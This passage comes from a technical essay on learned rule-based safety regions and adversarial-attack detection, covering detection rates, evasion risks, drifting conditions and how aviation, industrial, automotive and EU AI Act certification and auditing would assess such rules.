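They then mixed the attacked inputs with the originals and trained the Logic Learning Machine to tell them apart. The target class in this study is "attack", so the methods look for a region that contains attacks and no legitimate inputs. Inside starts from the rules for attacks, and Outside starts from the rules for legitimate inputs. The aim here is to eliminate false alarms, whereas the platoon regions were meant to eliminate missed collisions, so an input outside the attack region may still be an attack.

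Each cell below gives the share of attacks found, followed by the share of legitimate inputs that caused a false alarm.

| Data and attack | Inside | Outside | Zero-error rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, Carlini–Wagner | 45% / 3% | 1% / 0% | 44% / 4% |
| Network traffic, JSMA | 93% / 3% | 72% / 0% | 50% / 47% |
| Network traffic, FGSM | 62% / 4% | 25% / 0% | 42% / 39% |
| Platoon, Carlini–Wagner | 2% / 3% | 0% / 1% | – |
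| Platoon, JSMA | 56% / 7% | 26% / 1% | – |
| Platoon, FGSM | 29% / 26% | 0% / 0% | – |
| Jet engines, Carlini–Wagner | 1% / 2% | 0% / 0% | – |
| Jet engines, JSMA | 100% / 2% | 6% / 0% | 81% / 0% |
| Jet engines, FGSM | 81% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 77% / 0% |

Inside found more attacks than Outside in all nine cases, the reverse of the earlier result on safety regions. It also caused more false alarms in all nine, so this doesn't show that Inside is the better method. Some results are close to chance. On the network data, for example, the "zero-error" rules flagged 50% of the JSMA attacks and 47% of the legitimate inputs. No rule-based method found more than 45% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks on any dataset. According to Vaccari and colleagues, the reliable-AI methods are more likely than classical algorithms to detect an attack, but they still missed many in these tests.

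Even a low false alarm rate can be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose one network input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector matches the Inside result for JSMA. A million inputs would produce 930 correct alarms and almost 30,000 false ones, so only about 3% of the alarms would be real.

Another weakness is that some of the platoon thresholds are unrealistic. One attack region includes "packet error rate below 0" and another requires a rate above 1, both of which are impossible. A third includes braking harder than 8,000 N, beyond the limit of the platoon data used earlier. At least some of the attacks seem to have pushed values outside any realistic range. A simple plausibility check would catch such values, so a competent attacker would avoid them.

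The attackers in this study also targeted the neural network and did not try to evade the detector. Readable rules make evasion easier. One region flags network traffic if the average answer size exceeds 275.7, so an attacker who knows this can try to keep the average below that value. *From Graphs to Gates* (2025), a study of hidden communication in network traffic, notes that fixed detection rules quickly become less effective when attackers randomize their encodings or switch to encrypted channels.

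Koroma, Narteni and colleagues (2025), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection Filtering and Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Detect Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that a single rule identified every image from the Carlini–Wagner attack without a false alarm. They used UMAP, a technique that summarizes each image in a few coordinates, and trained a decision tree on those coordinates. With ten coordinates per image, the rule was "coordinate 9 above 5.113".

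This result needs a control experiment before anyone relies on it. Koroma and colleagues processed the clean and the attacked images separately, and UMAP can place the same kind of image differently from one run to the next. They saw this when the clusters of digits moved and flipped between two sets of clean images. If they fitted UMAP anew for the attacked images, the rule may only separate the two runs, not clean images from attacked ones. To check, they could process two sets of clean images separately and test whether a tree can distinguish them.

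Another reason for doubt is that the attack fooled the network on only 2.4% of the handwritten digits. Some attack software returns the original image when an attack fails. If that happened here, nearly all the "attacked" digits were identical to clean ones, and no genuine detector could have told them apart.

### When the same inputs lead to a different outcome

If its brakes wear out or the road becomes icy, a platoon that used to stop safely may collide. None of the five features records either change, so the readings can stay within the data limits and deep inside the safety region. The rule hits also stay the same, and every proof about the rules remains valid.

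The operator has to observe outcomes to discover that the link between features and outcome has changed. Neither tests on good roads nor proofs about the rules can reveal such a change.

The platoon could record the smallest gap after each braking event. Earlier, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.7% on the share of wrong safe verdicts for a region fixed before the test. If that were the true rate, the probability of four or more wrong verdicts in 100 independent braking events would be about 0.6%, so four gaps below 2 m would be strong evidence that the old estimate no longer applies. The operator can react before any gap falls below 2 m by watching for a steady decrease in the smallest gaps.

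Engineers could also add road grip and brake condition as features. An icy road would then be an unusual input, which the monitor could reject. The predictor would give reliable verdicts on ice only if the training and test runs included icy roads.

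## What certification rules ask for: test results, inspection of the model, or both

Most certification rules call for both test results and inspection of the model. They also call for process evidence, meaning records of how people chose the data, trained the model and kept the tests separate. No authority appears to have certified a system by the Outside or Inside method, so we can judge how either would fare only by comparing it with the existing rules.

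### Tests and coverage in aircraft software

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that software is fit for use in an aircraft. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and the European version is ED-12C. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. For the higher levels, the work includes these steps:

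1. Engineers write requirements and trace every piece of code to one of them.
2. They write tests from the requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs.
3. They run the tests and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. This is structural coverage.
4. They explain any part that no test exercised. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

At level C, the tests have to run every statement. Level B also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

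The platoon rule predicts a collision for more than 8 vehicles at more than 42 km/h. Three tests meet the level A criterion: nine vehicles at 50 km/h, nine at 30 km/h and seven at 50 km/h. The rule applies only to the first test, and each of the other two differs from the first test in one condition. But the three tests would give the same results if the speed threshold were 35 or 45 km/h.

For hand-written code, a requirement states the threshold, so a reviewer can check the code against the requirement and a tester can try values on either side of the threshold. No requirement specifies a learned threshold of 42, so coverage shows that the tests exercised the rule, but not that the rule is right.

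Coverage also can't reveal a missing rule. Tests can make all twelve low-loss rules apply without including any platoon from the 55 cells that no rule applies to. If the program stores the rules as a table of numbers and reads them in a loop, a few tests will cover the loop whatever the numbers are. A neural network is the extreme case, because nearly every input passes through the same calculations and one test can cover almost all the code.

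Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, so it differs from structural assessment, which evaluates the model itself. But DO-178C also requires engineers to review the code, and its supplement DO-333 lets them replace some tests with formal proofs.

### Learning assurance

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, proposes "learning assurance" for the parts of a system that learn from data. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) defines this as planned work that gives adequate confidence in two things. Developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and the result meets its requirements on new and disturbed inputs as well as familiar ones. Several of its objectives bear directly on a learned safety region:

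- **Independent testing.** Developers measure the final performance on a separate test set. If the result sends them back to change the model, they may need a new test set. The "rules with zero error", which Narteni and colleagues tuned on the platoon test runs, would need one.
- **Stable learning.** Developers analyse how the model changes if they replace or mislabel some training cases. This should expose rules like the one for neuroblastoma that appeared only if one particular patient was in the training set.
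- **Stability and robustness.** Developers test the trained model with sensor noise, edge cases, unfamiliar inputs and attacks.
- **Generalization.** Developers propose a bound that relates performance in development to performance on new data, then check it on the test set. The sample-compression bound for the Outside region is the kind of calculation that could serve here.
- **Faithful implementation.** Developers verify that the model kept its properties when they converted it for the target hardware. This check could catch the sign error that turns the Outside region's packet error limit of 0.415 into 0.445.

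EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations, which examine the model's behaviour around particular inputs. A small rule set can be checked on all inputs, as in the check of 1,080 cells, which covers every possible platoon. EASA also allows developers to choose a simpler, somewhat less accurate model if it meets the performance requirements, partly because simpler models are easier to explain.

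Even with these advantages, EASA currently accepts supervised learning only in components below the two highest aircraft assurance levels, A and B, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures. An aircraft version of the platoon predictor would probably fall into one of those levels if failing to predict a collision could kill people and there were no other safeguard.

Readable rules don't exempt a predictor either. The concept paper doesn't target rule-based algorithms that authorities have already certified, but the Logic Learning Machine learns from labelled cases, so it is supervised learning. Handwritten rules may also come into scope, because the proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, along with reinforcement learning and advanced automation. EASA (2026) released the proposal in June and took comments until 12 August.

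### Aviation rules still in draft

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. EASA is also writing general rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-independent, which again suggests that rule sets would get no special treatment.

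According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal, which will adapt the framework to separate areas of aviation, was planned for 2026 according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but AVweb still described it as forthcoming.

The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), whose joint committee dates from 2019, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public consultation on the draft until mid-September 2025. In its annual report of June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and a July copy of the working group's page showed a draft.

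The EUROCAE page describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic". That description doesn't fit a finished rule set, which always gives the same output for the same platoon. The difficulty with learned rules is that nobody specified the thresholds in advance.

American authorities face similar questions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, reviews available verification methods and describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

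### Industrial machinery

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. If a safety function is needed at most once a year, SIL 2 means it fails on 0.1% to 1% of demands. If it is needed more often, the level is based on the rate of dangerous failures, and SIL 1 means one every 100,000 to 1 million hours.

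The difference can change which SIL a safety region appears to meet. If each braking event that leads to a collision counts as a demand, the FNR is the probability of failure on demand, and an FNR just below 1% would correspond to SIL 2. If such an event occurs once in 1,000 hours and the platoon drives 2,000 hours a year, however, the system faces two demands a year, so the hourly target applies. An FNR of 1% would then mean one missed collision in 100,000 hours, which is right at the limit for SIL 1.

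An annex to the standard's 2010 edition applies the rule of three to existing software. At 95% confidence, SIL 2 in the low-demand case takes about 300 failure-free demands. That test record isn't enough on its own, and the standard also recommends techniques for each level, including code inspection, static analysis and functional testing. One of its tables advises against AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, which engineers often read as a warning against AI in safety functions generally.

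The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is more open to AI. It sorts AI technologies into three classes, depending on whether existing safety standards can cover them, can cover them with additional measures, or can't. It also describes using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. An engineer could program the two thresholds of the Outside region as such a guard. The code would be conventional, but the thresholds would still come from data and need their own evidence. The report contains no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been drafting TS 22440 to provide them.

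### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to cars and trucks, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. A learned predictor can also cause harm when every part works as designed, for example on an icy road. ISO 21448 (2022), known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers this problem.

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly. They search for unknown ones with methods such as long road trials and randomized simulation, and have to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Rule checks can guide this search by listing the platoons that no rule covers.

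ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data, verification and monitoring after release. It also calls for an assurance argument that connects this evidence to the claim that the AI component is safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard.

### The EU AI Act

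The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, excludes systems that automatically follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Logic Learning Machine learns its rules, so its predictors fall under the Act's definition even when people can read them easily.

It is less clear whether the definition covers handwritten programs. The same recital counts systems that infer from encoded human knowledge as AI, so an expert system like ONCOCIN might qualify even though people wrote all its rules. A handwritten program with learned thresholds copied into it probably still meets the definition, since the thresholds came from a search over data.

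Being an AI system isn't enough to trigger Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems. It requires:

- an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life
- a statement of the accuracy and the metrics used, in the instructions for use
- resilience to errors and faults, possibly through backups or fail-safe plans
- measures against attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

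The article sets no minimum accuracy and largely leaves the choice of metric to the provider, who might report the fatigue classifier's accuracy of 82% but not its FNR of 29%. Article 9 is stricter about testing, requiring metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. Under that rule, a region's FNR of zero would be poor evidence if the region's thresholds came from the same data.

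The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The list includes systems that monitor workers' performance and behaviour, so the fatigue predictor could fall under Article 15 from the earlier date.

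Article 15 would not apply directly to a predictor built into a vehicle or an aircraft. Under the Act, the EU must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. EASA's first proposal responds to that obligation.

### Three kinds of evidence

| Rule or standard | Behavioural evidence | Structural evidence | Process evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Tests written from requirements | Code review, and proofs if the developer chooses them; code coverage as a check on the tests | Plans, traceability, control of changes |
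| EASA, Issue 02 | Independent test set, stability and robustness tests | Checks that implementation preserved the model's properties | Data management, repeatable training |
| IEC 61508 | Functional and statistical tests | Code inspection, static analysis | Techniques for each SIL, independent assessment |
| ISO 21448 | Tests of known hazards, trials to find unknown ones | Analysis of weaknesses in the design | Records of scenarios, monitoring in service |
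| ISO/PAS 8800 | Tests against AI safety requirements | Safety analysis of the AI component | Data records, assurance argument |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set beforehand, declared accuracy | Description of the system's logic and design | Risk management, data governance, quality management |

Some entries could go in more than one column, since an analysis can use both the model's internals and records of its development. The process column has the most entries for learned models, because so much depends on how developers used the data. The Outside and Inside experiments are least useful to a certifier in this column, since the publications don't make clear which runs set the thresholds.

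### An assurance case for the platoon region

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard by requiring the case to give a rational justification that failures will stay below a stated limit. The assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues has a similar structure, starting with a risk analysis and moving through objectives, criteria and measures to an overall judgement.

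For the platoon, the main claim could be that the Outside region lets through at most 1% of collisions in service. This depends on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The region lets through at most 1% of simulated collisions | 299 new collisions, none of them inside the frozen region | Strong |
| 2. The software implements exactly this region | A solver check of the rules, and tests on both sides of each threshold | Strong |
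| 3. The simulator reproduces real collisions | Braking tests with real vehicles | Weak without such tests |
| 4. Service conditions resemble the simulated ones | Driving records, including weather and brake wear | Weak, because the five features leave out both |
| 5. The system relies on the region only when the platoon is inside it | A monitor that checks the data limits and the thresholds | Weak, because nobody knows the braking force in advance |

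The fifth claim is a condition on how the system uses the region. An Inside region could make this condition easier to meet, because a packet error rate of at most 0.2125 is enough, and a monitor can check that before the leader brakes. However, the Inside region's TNR is at most 0.13, compared with 0.34 for the Outside region.

The main claim requires all five of these claims to be true, so the doubts about them add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the first claim, certain of the second and 90% confident in each of the others. The doubts add up to at most 5 + 0 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 35%, which leaves at least 65% confidence in the main claim. Raising confidence in the first claim to 99% would take 459 new collisions instead of 299 and would raise that minimum only to 69%. Braking tests that raised confidence in the third claim from 90% to 98% would raise it to 73%. The simulator runs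 are cheap, but 30 of the 35 percentage points of doubt come from claims other than the first.

Engineers can also change the design so that the case relies less on the region. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish arguments by how much they rely on the AI component, or take "credit" for it. The case above relies on it heavily, because a wrong threshold can lead directly to a collision. If a conventional controller also kept a minimum gap based on the vehicles' worst braking performance, a wrong threshold would matter less. The assessor could then accept a higher FNR for the region but would have to examine the controller.

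### How much auditors need to see

Outside auditors can supply some of this evidence only if the developer gives them access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending queries and reading the answers isn't enough. Auditors with "white-box" access to a model's internals can search for failures more effectively and study the model's parts separately. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documentation and records of development. "Outside" has another meaning here, since it refers to process evidence.

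Developers reply that their models and data are trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score, with warnings about its limits, even though the company kept its method secret. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work in a secure environment or through a restricted interface, under legal duties of confidentiality, without taking a copy away.

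Under the AI Act, an outside body that assesses a high-risk system gets access to the training and test data. It can also demand access to the model, including its parameters, but only when this is necessary and other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The Act protects trade secrets during this process. Many providers will not face an outside assessment at this stage, because the Act lets them assess most of the listed uses themselves, including worker monitoring. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the source code later, under similar conditions.

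In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists as an open question what documentation, audit access and test evidence an authority needs, and what it can review directly. EASA also suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For the platoon, this would mean that a certifier might not have to inspect the proprietary software that learned the rules if someone else verified the finished region.

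The case for secrecy is weak for a region this small. An auditor who knew that the region had one upper limit on packet error rate and one on braking force could find both by repeatedly halving the range. Nine queries would locate the packet error limit to within 0.001, and ten would locate the braking force limit to within 10 N. A competitor with access to the product could do the same.

Queries cannot show whether the developer chose those limits before or after looking at the test runs. The auditor needs the data split and a log of the search, or enough new collisions to test the region again.
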